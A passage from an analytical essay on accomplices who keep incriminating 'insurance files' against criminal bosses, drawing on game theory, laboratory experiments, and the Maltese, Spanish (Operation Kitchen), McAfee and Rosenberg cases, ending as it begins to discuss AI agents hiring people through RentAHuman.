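Greenwald had told the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* that the US government should be on its knees every day praying that nothing happened to Snowden. The Week's *Is Edward Snowden blackmailing America?* collected reactions. The Watergate reporter Carl Bernstein called the remark "out of line". Elaine Radford of The Inquisitr could see it only as a threat of blackmail, and thought it close to extortion if it was meant to make the government drop its criminal case. Greenwald replied in the column that Common Dreams carried that he was stating facts, not making a threat.

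That reply doesn't settle much, since a blackmailer's threats can be factual too. What the keeper wants in return matters more. Berman (2010), in *Blackmail*, gives the usual legal rule that a person may threaten to do whatever he may lawfully do. An employee may threaten to resign, for example. Blackmail is the exception, because a man who could lawfully tell the police about a crime still may not demand money for keeping quiet about it.

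A keeper who asks only that his boss not murder him is asking for something the boss already owes him. *Thoughts on Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* defends Snowden on roughly these lines, as insuring himself against reprisals by a government that had killed its own citizens abroad without trial. But the government was entitled to prosecute him, so a threat to publish if it arrested him would have been a demand for a concession. When Greenwald described the arrangement to the Associated Press, he mentioned only violence, which fits the defense. He had earlier said that anything happening to Snowden would unlock the files, which could also cover arrest. Both sides of the quarrel could therefore cite him.

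An accomplice can turn to blackmail without having planned to, because the file that protects him can also earn him money. In the first example, the boss would gain 20 by killing the keeper but lose an extra 80, so he would rather pay the keeper up to 60 than kill him. The better the file protects its keeper, the more he could ask for.

An accomplice who keeps a file on his boss can't necessarily use it to extort money. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies threats by someone who can't commit himself to carrying them out if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, he can't extract money, because the victim knows he won't go through with it. Most accomplices are in this position while they are free and unsuspected, since the file would convict them too, so during that time it is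 much better at protecting their lives than at getting them money.

The result is different when release would benefit the keeper, as it might if a prosecutor were offering a pardon. Shavell and Spier found that the outcome then depends on whether the game has a known last day. If it does, the victim pays nothing and the keeper carries out the threat. On the last day the keeper would gain by releasing the file even after being paid, so the victim won't pay. With no payment to expect on the last day, the keeper would release the file the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If the game has no fixed end, the earlier version of the paper, Shavell and Spier (1995), describes an equilibrium in which the victim makes a stream of payments and the keeper holds back because he expects more.

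Suppose that handing the file to the police is worth 30 to the keeper, and that each month there is a 2% chance that the police learn the secret from someone else, making the file worthless. The boss then has to pay him a little over 0.6 at the end of each silent month to make waiting worthwhile. If the monthly risk is 10%, the price rises to about 3.3. Theuma was in a similar position in 2019, because Vincent Muscat was already talking to the police and could have given them the story first. A keeper may therefore raise his price without becoming greedier, because the file may soon be worthless to the police.

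A single large payment wouldn't solve the boss's problem, since the keeper could take it and still go to the police. Schwarz and Sonin, in *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments*, similarly find that when neither side can commit itself, a country threatened with war appeases the aggressor better with a continuous stream of concessions than with a lump sum. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, models blackmail directly, and the central problem is also commitment, because the blackmailer can't bind himself not to come back for more, whatever he has already received. In equilibrium he also receives what Leppämäki calls a blackmail premium, which compensates him for not taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

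An accomplice can profit from being unable to promise credibly that a demand is his last, but it also puts him in danger. Killing him would save the boss every future payment, so G includes those payments. In the first example, the file protects the keeper only while the boss expects to pay him less than 60 in total. A request for 5 is small, but if the boss expects one every year for fifteen years, the total is 75 and the file no longer protects the keeper. After the first request, the boss has to guess the total, and he has no reason to believe any assurance the keeper gives him.

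Payments in instalments are weak evidence of who was wronging whom. This includes the €400,000 that Fenech called blackmail and prosecutors called the cost of a cover-up. A guilty man buying silence would pay bit by bit because only the prospect of more money keeps the other man quiet, and an innocent man would have the same reason to do so if a desperate acquaintance could falsely accuse him.

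## When both sides hold evidence

A boss often has evidence against his accomplice too. He may have evidence of an initiation crime, or his own recording of the job, and he can threaten to release it if the accomplice disobeys him, asks for money or talks to the police. The accomplice's file doesn't make that evidence less damaging, but it can make the boss reluctant to release it if he expects the accomplice's evidence to come out in return.

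When each side can ruin the other, they may settle into a stand-off in which neither dares disclose anything. The alternative is exposure, in which one discloses and both suffer. Gambetta and Przepiorka quote Noel Biderman, who ran the adultery website Ashley Madison and recommended the stand-off to his customers. He advised anyone who wanted a discreet affair to rely on "mutually assured destruction" and pick a lover who was taking the same risk. But a stand-off between two people doesn't stop a third from disclosing the secret, and hackers later published the site's customer records, often with catastrophic results for the people in them.

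The boss's risk in disclosing evidence also depends on which crime it concerns. A tape of a murder he ordered incriminates him along with the accomplice, so he would hesitate to release it even if the accomplice had no file. Releasing proof of an old robbery that the accomplice confessed to when he joined the gang may pose no risk to the boss. The accomplice's file protects him most against evidence like the robbery confession, because little else would stop the boss from using it.

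### Who gives way first

Suppose the two men quarrel over a payment worth 10 to each of them, and the longer they quarrel, the more likely one of them is to disclose his evidence in anger. Either can end the quarrel by giving up the 10. Holding out makes sense for a man only while the chance of exposure, multiplied by the loss he would suffer from it, is less than 10, so the man with more to lose gives way first.

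| Situation | Boss's loss | Accomplice's loss | Highest risk the boss accepts | Highest risk the accomplice accepts | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence proves the accomplice's part better than the boss's | 100 | 200 | 10% | 5% | Accomplice |
| The boss has a fortune and a reputation to lose | 100 | 40 | 10% | 25% | Boss |
| The accomplice has a pardon | 100 | 5 | 10% | Any | Boss |

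An accomplice with a good file can easily be in the first row. Theuma's tapes and testimony established that he had been the middleman, but a jury found the case against Fenech insufficient. Until he had a pardon, Theuma may well have had more to fear from his own tapes than Fenech did.

The table also assumes that each man knows how badly exposure would hurt the other. A boss who overestimates his accomplice's fear will hold out too long, and the quarrel may end in an exposure that neither wanted.

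### Retaliating after the event

A stand-off works only if each man believes that the other would retaliate after being exposed, even though retaliation could no longer save him. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a letter ordering British submarine crews to retaliate after an attack. Retaliation would then be pointless, so an enemy might doubt that anyone would order it, but an order that nobody can withdraw removes the doubt. *Noncooperative dynamics in election interference* (2019) cites the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", an automated system built to answer any nuclear strike on the country with an all-out launch against the United States.

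A dead man's switch also makes an accomplice's threat to retaliate believable, though he needs it mainly in case the boss kills him. If the boss only exposes him, he can still release his own file, has little left to lose by doing so, and may get a lighter sentence for it. His threat is therefore easier to believe than one from a country that has already been ruined.

The boss can set up a dead man's switch too. In the submarine example, whoever commits first has the advantage, because the other side has to respond to a threat it can no longer change. Once the boss has arranged for compromising material about the accomplice to come out if the boss is charged, the accomplice has a reason to refuse a prosecutor's offer.

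Having two switches also makes an accidental release more likely. If each has a 2% chance a year of an accidental release, and one man's release sets off the other's, the chance that both men are exposed by mistake is almost 4% a year, or about 33% over ten years.

### The Bologna experiment

Gambetta and Przepiorka tested whether people cooperate better when each can get the other punished. They recruited 186 students at the University of Bologna for sessions on 25 February and 1 March 2016, according to their data record (Gambetta and Przepiorka 2023).

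The students played the venture game, in which two players each decide separately whether to trust the other in a joint venture, such as a robbery. If either stays out, both receive €4.50. If both trust each other, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, and both receive €6.50, or run off with €8.50, and his partner loses €1. Sharing is better for both than staying out. But a player who expects every guard to run off does better to stay out, because a venture would earn him an average of only €3.75.

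In the first part, the students played eight rounds with randomly chosen partners, deciding in advance what they would do if they won the toss. The 94 who chose to run off with the money at least three times were labeled "hawks". The other 92, including some who had mostly stayed out, were labeled "doves". The students hadn't known they would be labeled. A hawk's label served as the compromising information about him.

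The researchers then split the students into two groups, only one of which played with a penalty. Each group played nine rounds in which the computer showed everyone's label, then nine in which players chose whether to reveal theirs. In the penalty group, a player could pay €0.50 at the end of a round to fine a partner €4, but only if both had entered the venture and the partner was a known hawk. The fine represented what the police or a spouse would do after a tip-off. Hawks who kept their labels hidden could not be fined.

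When two known hawks had both entered the venture, each could fine his partner, not fine him, or choose "no unless my partner chooses yes". If both chose the third option, neither paid a fine. If one chose it and the other chose to fine him, both paid. This option resembles a dead man's switch because a player sets it before he knows what his partner will do, and the partner can't escape retaliation by striking first. The computer always carried it out, whereas a lawyer or server might fail to.

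The option could also protect cheats. A hawk who had just run off with the money could choose it, and his victim would then lose €4 by fining him. A stand-off between a boss and an accomplice has the same weakness. It discourages disclosure whatever the reason for it, so it protects a boss who never pays what he promised as well as one who does.

In theory, the penalty should not have worked between selfish players. A hawk whose partner has already cheated him gains nothing by spending €0.50 on revenge, so the partner has no reason to fear it. The paper's explanation is that some hawks may be vengeful. A hawk who runs off with the loot keeps €8.50 if his victim lets it pass and €4.50 if the victim fines him. If half of hawks would take revenge, he can expect €6.50 on average, the same as from sharing, and if more than half would, he does better to share.

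The regression coefficients in Gambetta and Przepiorka's supplement give the share of decisions in which players entered the venture and chose to share, when both labels were known:

| Condition | Doves with doves | Hawks with hawks |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shown automatically, no penalty | 63% | 23% |
| Players choose whether to reveal, no penalty | 63% | 10% |
| Labels shown automatically, penalty | 79% | 39% |
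| Players choose whether to reveal, penalty | 75% | 67% |

Hawks who revealed themselves and faced a penalty cooperated about as much as doves did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the penalty, hawks mostly cheated each other, so loyalty among people with the same label doesn't explain their cooperation.

The 67% comes from very few decisions, though, perhaps ten. If about half the hawks were in the penalty group, they revealed their labels about 95 times in roughly 420 choices, and only about one in nine of their partners would have been another hawk who had done the same. These hawks had also chosen to reveal their labels, and may have understood the game better than the rest. The rise from 23% to 39% when the computer showed the labels is smaller but more reliable, since no hawk could opt out.

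With the penalty, 22% of hawks revealed themselves, compared with 44% without it. The researchers had expected the rate to rise, because the penalty made revealing useful. About 84% of doves revealed themselves either way. A hawk gained little by hiding, because partners assumed that anyone hiding a label was a hawk, but nobody could fine him if he hid. The paper describes most of the hawks as "unsophisticated opportunists".

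The experiment came closest to a boss with kompromat and an accomplice without a file when it paired a hawk with a dove. When both labels were shown automatically, only the dove could impose a fine. Hawks stayed out of the venture in 55% of these decisions, compared with 7% when there was no penalty. The paper suggests that hawks feared resentful doves would fine them for their past behaviour even if the hawks shared. Kompromat secures obedience only if its target believes that obeying will keep him safe.

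### What does not carry over

The hawks who cooperated most had offered their secrets, as Schelling's kidnapped prisoner would have done. An accomplice usually takes his evidence without asking, often after the crime, so it can't persuade the boss to trust him beforehand. If the boss finds out, he may see the evidence as a first step towards betrayal. In the experiment's closest match to this situation, the computer showed the labels, and hawks shared in 39% of decisions.

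Both hawks in a pair also faced the same €4 fine and knew it, while a boss and his accomplice seldom stand to lose the same amount. The experiment used one-off encounters to exclude any effect of a continuing relationship, but an accomplice may have worked for his boss for years. The researchers didn't test cases where someone commits a new offence to have a secret to share.

Gambetta and Przepiorka list further limits to the strategy. Nobody wants to be the first to confess. A kidnapper who returns a hostage gives up his leverage, but someone who returns compromising evidence may have kept a copy. If the police arrest one partner and offer him leniency to incriminate the other, that can change what both stand to gain.

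The strategy also doesn't work among people whom the authorities can't or won't punish, so they need some other guarantee. The paper quotes a state witness who testified in 1992 that Colombian cocaine traffickers and their Calabrian mafia partners sent each other their own people as hostages. An accomplice whose boss controls the prosecutors has the same problem, as anyone relying on the Melnychenko tapes would have had while Kuchma was president.

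### Partners who cheat each other

The Bologna game gave hawks a way to punish each other. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Rome that shows how partners in dishonesty behave when they can judge each other only by their records. The researchers had 378 students cheat the experimenters in pairs, with a chance to cheat each other as well.

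A student could stay out of the game and earn 2 units of the experiment's currency. If two students entered, the first rolled a die privately and reported a number, true or not. The second saw the report, then did the same. If the reports matched, each earned that number. If the second reported exactly one less, he earned the sum of both numbers and the first got nothing. Any other combination paid neither. Two partners who both claimed a six earned 6 each, but the second could claim a five and take 11. Honest players could expect only 1.07 each, so entering made sense only for someone who expected his partner to lie to the experimenters but not cheat him.

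The students played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six. In some groups, each player saw only the current partner's last report, with or without a symbol identifying him. In others, each player saw the last reports of everyone in the group who had played, with their symbols.

| What players could see | Pairs that both reported six | Pairs in which the second cheated the first |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's last report, no identity | 9% | 37% |
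| Partner's last report and identity | 12% | 39% |
| Everyone's last report and identity | 39% | 31% |

Public information made the best outcome much more common, but nearly a third of ventures still ended in betrayal. The groups with public information happened to include more students with experience of laboratory experiments, but the difference in outcomes remained when the researchers controlled for this.

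Students who had cheated more when rolling dice alone were more likely to betray a partner. For each increase of one in the average number a student had reported alone, the chance of betrayal was 5.6 percentage points higher. The people most willing to break rules for a boss may therefore also be the most willing to turn on him, and an accomplice has the same reason to distrust the boss.

Some second players reported a number that left both players with nothing. Andrighetto and colleagues think these players most likely wanted to punish a partner for reporting too low a number or to signal that they were willing to cooperate in future. If some were punishing their partners, that supports the idea that people will accept a loss to get revenge. A threat to retaliate depends on that willingness when there is no dead man's switch to carry it out.

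### What an offer of leniency changes

An accomplice has little reason to report his boss if he would receive the full punishment too. *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions* (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2005) shows how a reduced punishment can make the threat to report believable. In the paper's model, a businessman bribes an official, who may take the money and do nothing in return. Both have evidence of the deal, and the paper compares this evidence to a hostage.

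Suppose the businessman's fine is 100, investigators have a 10% chance of finding the evidence by themselves, and the official's favour is worth 50 to the businessman. If the official has cheated him, keeping quiet costs him an expected fine of 10. If the official has delivered, keeping quiet is worth 35, because a 90% chance of keeping the 50 is worth 45 and the expected fine is 10. If he reports, the authorities confiscate any gain and he pays whatever fine applies.

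| Result of reporting | If the official cheated him | If the official delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine of 100 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Reduced fine of 5 | Reports | Stays silent |
| Reward of 40 | Reports | Reports |

With the reduced fine, the businessman will use the evidence if the official breaks his promise and keep it secret otherwise. This is what a keeper would want, but Buccirossi and Spagnolo see it as a danger because moderate leniency could make corrupt deals possible that neither side would otherwise risk. With the large reward, the businessman reports whether or not the official keeps his promise, so an official who expects this has no reason to deal with him.

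The model concerns people who come forward before anyone has caught them, but the same arithmetic suggests what an arrest does. If the chance of conviction rises from 10% to 90%, keeping quiet about an official who has delivered is worth −85 to the businessman instead of 35, so he will report the official if his own fine for doing so is below 85. The offer that had kept both men to their bargain now gives him a reason to break it, even though neither has cheated.

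Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, observed similar choices in a laboratory. They paired 256 students in Rome as competing firms that could illegally agree on prices. A player could undercut his partner and report the agreement either secretly, before the partner saw the price, or openly afterwards.

When both players had to pay the full fine after a report, victims seldom reported a partner who had undercut them. With a fine of 200 points, they did so 20% of the time. With a fine of 1,000, they did so 12.5% of the time when the authorities had no chance of finding the agreement themselves, and 3% when the authorities had a 2% chance. An accomplice who faces full punishment therefore can't easily use his file to enforce a promise, and a heavier punishment is likely to make his threat less credible.

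When a player who reported alone paid no fine, between 54% and 100% of those who undercut a partner also secretly reported him, depending on the fine and the chance of detection. In 64% of secret reports, both partners had reported at the same time. This immunity also made players less willing to start an illegal agreement. With a fine of 1,000 and no chance of detection except through a report, it reduced attempts by 26 percentage points more than the fine alone.

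The students had equal access to immunity, so it favoured neither of them. After a murder, prosecutors decide who is offered immunity, and they usually want to use the lower man against the higher one. Malta, for example, pardoned Theuma and refused to pardon Fenech. If only the accomplice gets an offer, he moves to the last row of the earlier table, where he loses almost nothing from exposure and the boss still loses 100. The boss's evidence about the same crime also becomes much less of a threat, because the accomplice has already confessed to it.

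This works only if the accomplice can rely on the state to keep its side of the bargain. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2014), in *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime*, studied Italy before and after a 1991 programme for accomplices who testify. The programme appears to have strengthened both deterrence and prosecution, but its effect depended on how efficient the courts were. A pardon may also cover only the crime prosecutors are investigating. If it leaves out a robbery that the boss can prove the accomplice committed, the boss can still threaten to expose it.

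## How bosses respond and how the protection fails

A boss who learns that an accomplice has a file on him can go after the file instead of harming the man or putting up with him. If the boss finds the last copy, or convinces everyone that the accomplice is a liar, he no longer has much to lose by harming him.

Spanish prosecutors say that officials tried most of this on Luis Bárcenas, a former treasurer of the party that governed Spain at the time. The accused deny it, and the court that tried them has not yet ruled.

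### The treasurer and Operation Kitchen

Bárcenas ran the finances of the conservative Partido Popular (PP) for many years, first as manager and then as treasurer. In January 2013 the newspaper El País published pages from his handwritten ledgers, which recorded undeclared donations to the party and payments to its leaders. Bárcenas has testified that the initials "M.R." in them stood for Mariano Rajoy, who was prime minister when El País published them. In June 2013 a judge jailed Bárcenas during the investigation of Gürtel, a corruption case that involved the party's funding. From prison he threatened to "pull off the blanket", or tell everything, according to RTVE's *Claves del juicio por el caso Kitchen* (2026).

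Once the ledgers were published, he could no longer use them as a threat. He still had documents about campaign funding and, he says, recordings of party leaders. Prosecutors allege that the Interior Ministry set up a secret police operation, known as Kitchen, to take this material before the Gürtel judge could see it.

The trial opened on 6 April 2026 at the Audiencia Nacional, the Madrid court that hears Spain's largest corruption cases, and ended in late July. Prosecutors want 19 years in prison for José Manuel Villarejo, a retired police commissioner. They want 15 each for former interior minister Jorge Fernández Díaz, his deputy Francisco Martínez and two senior police officers, and a little over 12 for Bárcenas's driver, Sergio Ríos, according to La Nueva España's *La Fiscalía mantiene su petición de 15 años de cárcel* (2026). In an order dated 18 November, the court said judgment was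 still pending, according to El Español's *La Justicia desoye al PSOE y rechaza investigar al PP* (2026).

Nobody denies that the police spied on Bárcenas's family and associates, because officers documented the surveillance in more than twenty reports. The dispute is over the operation's purpose, according to Sánchez Castrillo (2026) in *Los acusados de 'Kitchen' mantienen hasta el final un relato defensivo*. The defendants say it was a lawful search for money Bárcenas had hidden abroad, but the prosecutor replied that the Gürtel investigators already had the details of his Swiss accounts. Fernández Díaz told the court that the alleged plot was a fantasy, and his lawyer argued that an intelligence operation had existed but that the minister never knew about it.

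### Leaving no record

The safest boss never gives an accomplice anything to keep. He gives orders aloud and in private, words them vaguely and passes them through intermediaries. But anyone who handles the boss's money has their own reasons to write things down.

Bárcenas told the court that he once took Rajoy an envelope with what remained in the PP's secret fund, along with the last page of its accounts. By his account, Rajoy asked how they could keep such papers. Notimérica's *Bárcenas confirma que le pidió a un compañero de prisión* (2026) reports that he answered that the accounts were a guarantee from Álvaro Lapuerta, his predecessor as treasurer, that they had received and spent the money properly. He said Rajoy then turned in his chair and shredded the page, which was a photocopy. Rajoy, who was a witness and not a defendant, testified that the story was "absolutely false", according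 to Antena 3's *Rajoy niega haber destruido pruebas y haber recibido un sobre con dinero*.

Whether or not the scene took place, the reason Bárcenas gave for keeping the accounts is plausible. A treasurer who carries envelopes of undeclared cash has no bank statements to prove that he stole none of it, so he keeps a ledger to protect himself from his own side. A boss who doesn't trust him completely has to allow the ledger, and allowing it helps to create an insurance file, even if nobody thinks of it as one.

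Nicknames let an accomplice keep a record without naming the boss. The lead investigator testified that Villarejo's diaries called Rajoy "the Beard" and "the Asturian". Rajoy replied that people could call him what they liked and that the lawyers should ask them. A nickname makes it easier for the boss to deny that it refers to him, and the record then depends on a witness to interpret it, as Theuma had to do for the jury in Malta.

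### Finding and seizing the file

Bárcenas says he had two copies of his recordings, one on a USB drive and one in cloud storage. He took the drive to his wife's art restoration studio in case the police searched his home. When he looked for it in 2015, after his release from pre-trial detention, it was gone, according to El Español's *Bárcenas declara que la 'trama Kitchen' le robó un audio* (2026).

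The weak point in Bárcenas's storage was probably his driver, Ríos. A former head of security at the PP had recommended Ríos, and Bárcenas trusted him completely. Bárcenas says Ríos had keys to the studio and that he had Ríos move boxes of documents there from party headquarters. La Voz de Galicia's *Bárcenas confirma que encargó a otro preso borrar audios relacionados con Rajoy* (2026) reports that Bárcenas also left his phone in the car whenever he went to a meeting, inside a signal-blocking pouch that Ríos had made for him. The pouch would have prevented tracking, but Ríos could still have handed the phone to someone else.

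Ríos admits that he was an informer. He says Villarejo told him that unless he cooperated, he might be charged with helping to launder money because he had handled €500 notes for the family (Pascual, 2026, *El exchófer de Bárcenas dice que se vio obligado a actuar*). Prosecutors say he also received payments from secret state funds and a job in the police. He denies any part in stealing devices and told the court that he did not remember Villarejo asking him to recover recordings (Gómez and Castro, 2026, *El exchófer de Bárcenas reconoce que actuó como confidente de Villarejo*).

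Someone did get hold of some of Bárcenas's papers. Police found several documents about party funding at Villarejo's home in 2017, and Bárcenas identified them in court as his own. This is much better evidence than his word about the USB drive, since Villarejo had the papers and must have got them from someone. It doesn't show who ordered the operation or whether the aim was to hide the papers from a judge.

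If Bárcenas's account is true, he could have reported the missing drive but had no intention of revealing that recordings existed and that someone had stolen them. A thief who steals an insurance file can usually count on the owner's silence, because reporting the theft would mean telling the police what was in the file.

### Buying the keeper or pressing him

Cremona tried to talk Theuma into destroying his tapes. Bárcenas testified that lawyers visited him in prison and pressed him with the prospect of getting his wife out of the criminal case, and that he agreed in return to destroy his recordings (Diario de León's *Bárcenas dice que Rajoy «destruyó en una trituradora» pruebas*). He paid a fellow prisoner with computer skills about €4,500 to go into the cloud account while on leave from prison. His handwritten note told the man to destroy all the audio of "M.R." when Bárcenas gave the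 order: "Nothing must remain. It's my commitment."

Police arrested the prisoner within hours of his leaving. The prosecutor says the defendants had watched the prisoner's every move, but that there is no evidence that they obtained the files or that he completed the task. Bárcenas says the cloud account was empty when he was released. Nobody has found the recordings, and Bárcenas admits that nobody else has heard them.

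The note supports his claim that the recordings existed, because few people would pay to delete files they don't have. But he could have been bluffing, and a note about destroying the recordings would make the bluff more convincing to anyone in the party who heard about it.

His account also shows why buying a file is risky. When he wrote that nothing must remain, he still believed the USB drive was in the studio. If the deletion had gone as planned, the party would have got an empty cloud account and he would still have had a copy.

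Buying silence also leaves contradictory testimony. In 2019 Bárcenas told a judge that he had "never" recorded anyone in the party. He now says he was negotiating a truce with the PP at the time, in which the two sides would not attack each other, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bárcenas declara que grabó a Rajoy destruyendo papeles de la caja B* (2026). Nació Digital's *Rajoy ho nega tot davant el jutge de la Kitchen* reports that Rajoy denies ever pressing him over his testimony, though he admits sending the message "Luis, be strong" when the scandal broke. Anyone who now wants to use Bárcenas as a witness has to explain his 2019 answer, whichever version is true.

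### Collecting evidence in return

A boss can also gather evidence against the keeper. If the threat of using it keeps the keeper quiet, the boss has less reason to kill him, so the keeper can be safer but less free. The threat works only if the boss can choose whether to use the evidence. If the Kitchen defendants are telling the truth and were looking for Bárcenas's hidden money, the police would have had to give whatever they found to a judge, and nobody could have offered to withhold it in exchange for his silence.

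People who collect evidence for a boss can keep files of their own. Martínez, the deputy minister, had a notary certify messages he had exchanged with Fernández Díaz, the minister, and the prosecutor relied on them. An expert witness for the minister claimed to see signs that the messages had been manipulated. The certification doesn't settle this, because the notary could confirm only what was on the phone on the day of certification.

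Villarejo took notes of his meetings and calls and made many recordings, which police found when they searched his homes. The prosecutor argued that he might boast or exaggerate to others but "doesn't deceive himself" in his diaries, according to El Correo Gallego's *El juicio del caso Kitchen que ha sentado en el banquillo* (2026). The argument is reasonable for entries he never expected anyone to read, but weaker if he thought he might one day need the diaries to protect himself.

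Villarejo also recorded people who were not on trial. In one conversation, María Dolores de Cospedal, then the PP's general secretary, says it would be better to stop "the business of the little notebook", which El Español takes to mean Bárcenas's ledgers. A judge briefly investigated her in 2021 and dropped her from the case, and in 2023 the court declined to reopen it over the recordings. The Socialist party, which can take part in such prosecutions under Spanish law, asked the court again to investigate her. The court refused in November 2026 because judges had already assessed the recordings and the trial was over. Onda Cero's *La Audiencia Nacional rechaza citar a Cospedal como imputada* reports that the judges found only one recording new and thought it too weak to reopen the case.

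### Discrediting the keeper in advance

Rajoy told the court that he didn't believe Bárcenas had any recordings, because Bárcenas would have released them as he had released many other documents. That is a fair argument about an ordinary leaker, but a weaker one about someone keeping a file to bargain with, since he would have to hold it back. Bárcenas had strong reasons to use such a recording after the courts convicted him, but by his account it had disappeared by then.

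The boss's best way to discredit the keeper is usually to point to the keeper's own past conduct. The Gürtel court sentenced Bárcenas to 29 years, capped at 12, and he served a little over eight of them in prison. He had hidden money abroad, denied under questioning that he had recorded anyone, and changed his account of what he paid the prisoner. His story about the shredder could still be true, but a listener who has to choose between his word and Rajoy's will give this history some weight.

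The ledgers held up better, partly because investigators could compare them with other evidence. In 2021 the Audiencia Nacional found that the party had paid for part of the work on its headquarters from an off-the-books fund.

Discrediting a keeper also puts him in more danger. If people no longer believe him, the boss would lose little from the file's release and can harm him with less risk. Known liars therefore have the weakest protection, even when their files are genuine.

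### John McAfee's 31 terabytes

John McAfee, founder of the antivirus company McAfee, had no known boss, but he claimed to hold files on corrupt governments while he was avoiding American tax charges. In 2019 he wrote on Twitter that if he was arrested or disappeared, more than 31 terabytes of incriminating data would go to the press. The Daily Dot reports that in January 2020 he claimed to have "not just a dead man switch, but a twice daily check in switch".

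Spanish police arrested John McAfee in October 2020 at the request of the United States. On 23 June 2021 he was found dead in his cell near Barcelona, hours after a court had approved his extradition. His lawyer and the Catalan justice department described the death as an apparent suicide, according to *Rumors surrounding John McAfee’s death linked to QAnon conspiracy* (Czopek, 2021). His earlier tweets denying that he intended to kill himself fed conspiracy theories.

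No authentic release is publicly known, either from his months in prison or since his death. By his own description, his arrest alone should have triggered one. He may have called it off, or the switch may have failed, but he was most likely bluffing.

After John McAfee died, rumours circulated but no files appeared. A building in Surfside, Florida, collapsed the day after his death, and people shared a screenshot of a tweet in which he appeared to say that his hard drives were in a flat nearby. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2021) found no trace of the tweet in his account and no record that he owned property near the building. *Did John McAfee Put A Dead Man's Switch On Ethereum?* (2021) judged it unlikely that he had used a blockchain to arrange a leak, as another rumour claimed. In January 2025 his account began promoting a cryptocurrency, and people shared a video of him as if it were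 new. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2025) found that the video had been online since at least 2023.

His claim was a poor deterrent even if people believed it. The officials he had threatened to name first were a CIA agent and two Bahamians, and none of them decided whether Spain would arrest him. That decision belonged to officers and judges who had no reason to think the files would hurt them.

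### Rodrigo Rosenberg's video

On 10 May 2009 gunmen killed Rodrigo Rosenberg, a Guatemalan lawyer, while he was cycling near his home in Guatemala City. At his funeral the next day, an acquaintance handed out copies of a video Rosenberg had recorded shortly before his death. In it he said that if people were watching, President Álvaro Colom had had him murdered. He said he was killed because he had represented the businessman Khalil Musa, whom gunmen had killed a month earlier along with his daughter Marjorie, and because he knew about corruption behind their deaths.

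Colom denied it, and large crowds demanded his resignation. The case went to the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala, a UN-backed body that investigated crimes alongside the country's prosecutors. In January 2010 its head, the Spanish jurist Carlos Castresana, announced that Rosenberg had arranged his own death. Rosenberg had told relatives of his former wife that a man was extorting him and asked them to help have the man killed. They found gunmen, who did not know that their target was also the client. Telephone records were central to the finding. Investigators traced the threatening calls Rosenberg had complained of to a phone that his driver had bought for him.

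The commission found no evidence that Colom was involved. Rosenberg had been close to Marjorie Musa, and Castresana described him as a grieving man who blamed the government for her death but could not prove it. He may have sincerely believed his accusation about the Musas, but he knew that his accusation about his own death was false.

Rosenberg's video had the same form as an insurance file, although he wasn't an accomplice and didn't want protection. It persuaded people for reasons that would apply to any file released when its maker dies. He had predicted his murder, which suggested that he knew who was behind it. He also seemed to have nothing to gain from lying, and most people assume that nobody would die for a false accusation. But a man who arranges his own death can predict it and seem just as credible.

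An automatic switch would have published Rosenberg's video just as the mourners did. Custodians who wanted to investigate the death first would have needed telephone records, and the commission took eight months to reach its conclusion. A release on death can establish only that the keeper made the file while he was alive and wanted people to see it. The accusation needs its own evidence, and the video contained only Rosenberg's word. A genuine recording of Colom giving an order would have been equally strong evidence if Rosenberg had died of natural causes.

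### Why successful files are hard to count

Chen, Theuma and Bárcenas are known because the police arrested them. When a file works, the keeper stays alive, the boss keeps worrying, and neither has any reason to mention it, so there is nothing for reporters or courts to find.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 insurance files, and the public eventually learns of 5% of those that work and 60% of those that fail.

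| Files that work | Known successes | Known failures | Failures among known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 20 | 360 | 95% |

Most of the known cases are failures in both versions, even though the device works four times out of five in the first. Nobody knows the real percentages, so nobody can calculate from the known cases how often the device actually works.

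A keeper's survival doesn't necessarily show that the file worked either, since most bosses don't kill most of their accomplices. If 95 of every 100 accomplices would come to no harm without a file, and 98 would come to no harm with one, then only three of those 98 are safe because of their files.

Some failures are just as hard to see. If a boss finds the only copy and then kills its keeper, the death looks like an accident or a murder with no sign that a file was involved. Bluffs are also hard to count, because few people who merely claim to have a file become as famous as McAfee.

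Better evidence would have to come from people who had no need to advertise their files. Former accomplices who testify for the state could say whether they kept anything and whether their bosses knew, though a witness hoping for leniency may exaggerate the danger he was in. Wiretaps made for other purposes avoid that problem, because they record people discussing their files before anything has gone wrong. Malta's security service used such a wiretap to record Brincat advising Theuma, and would have had the calls even if nobody had ever arrested Theuma.

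## What people hired by an AI system could record

Chen and Theuma knew their bosses, and Theuma could carry a dictaphone into the room. Someone who takes a job from an AI system has only text on a screen and may never learn whether a person was behind the job. An AI agent is a program that uses the kind of model behind chatbots to carry out a task over many steps, sending messages and operating websites with little supervision. If its user gives it money to spend, it can pay people to do things it can't do itself. An agent that hires people this way is an AI principal, whether it is working for its user or pursuing its own goals.

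### How AI agents began to hire people

The best-known site for this is RentAHuman, which the software developer Alexander Liteplo launched at the start of February 2026. People create profiles with their skills, location and rates. An agent can search the profiles, post a task and arrange payment through the site's application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. At launch, workers received stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*.

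Workers signed up much faster than jobs appeared. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 job listings in a download of the site's public listings on 20 February. By July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*.

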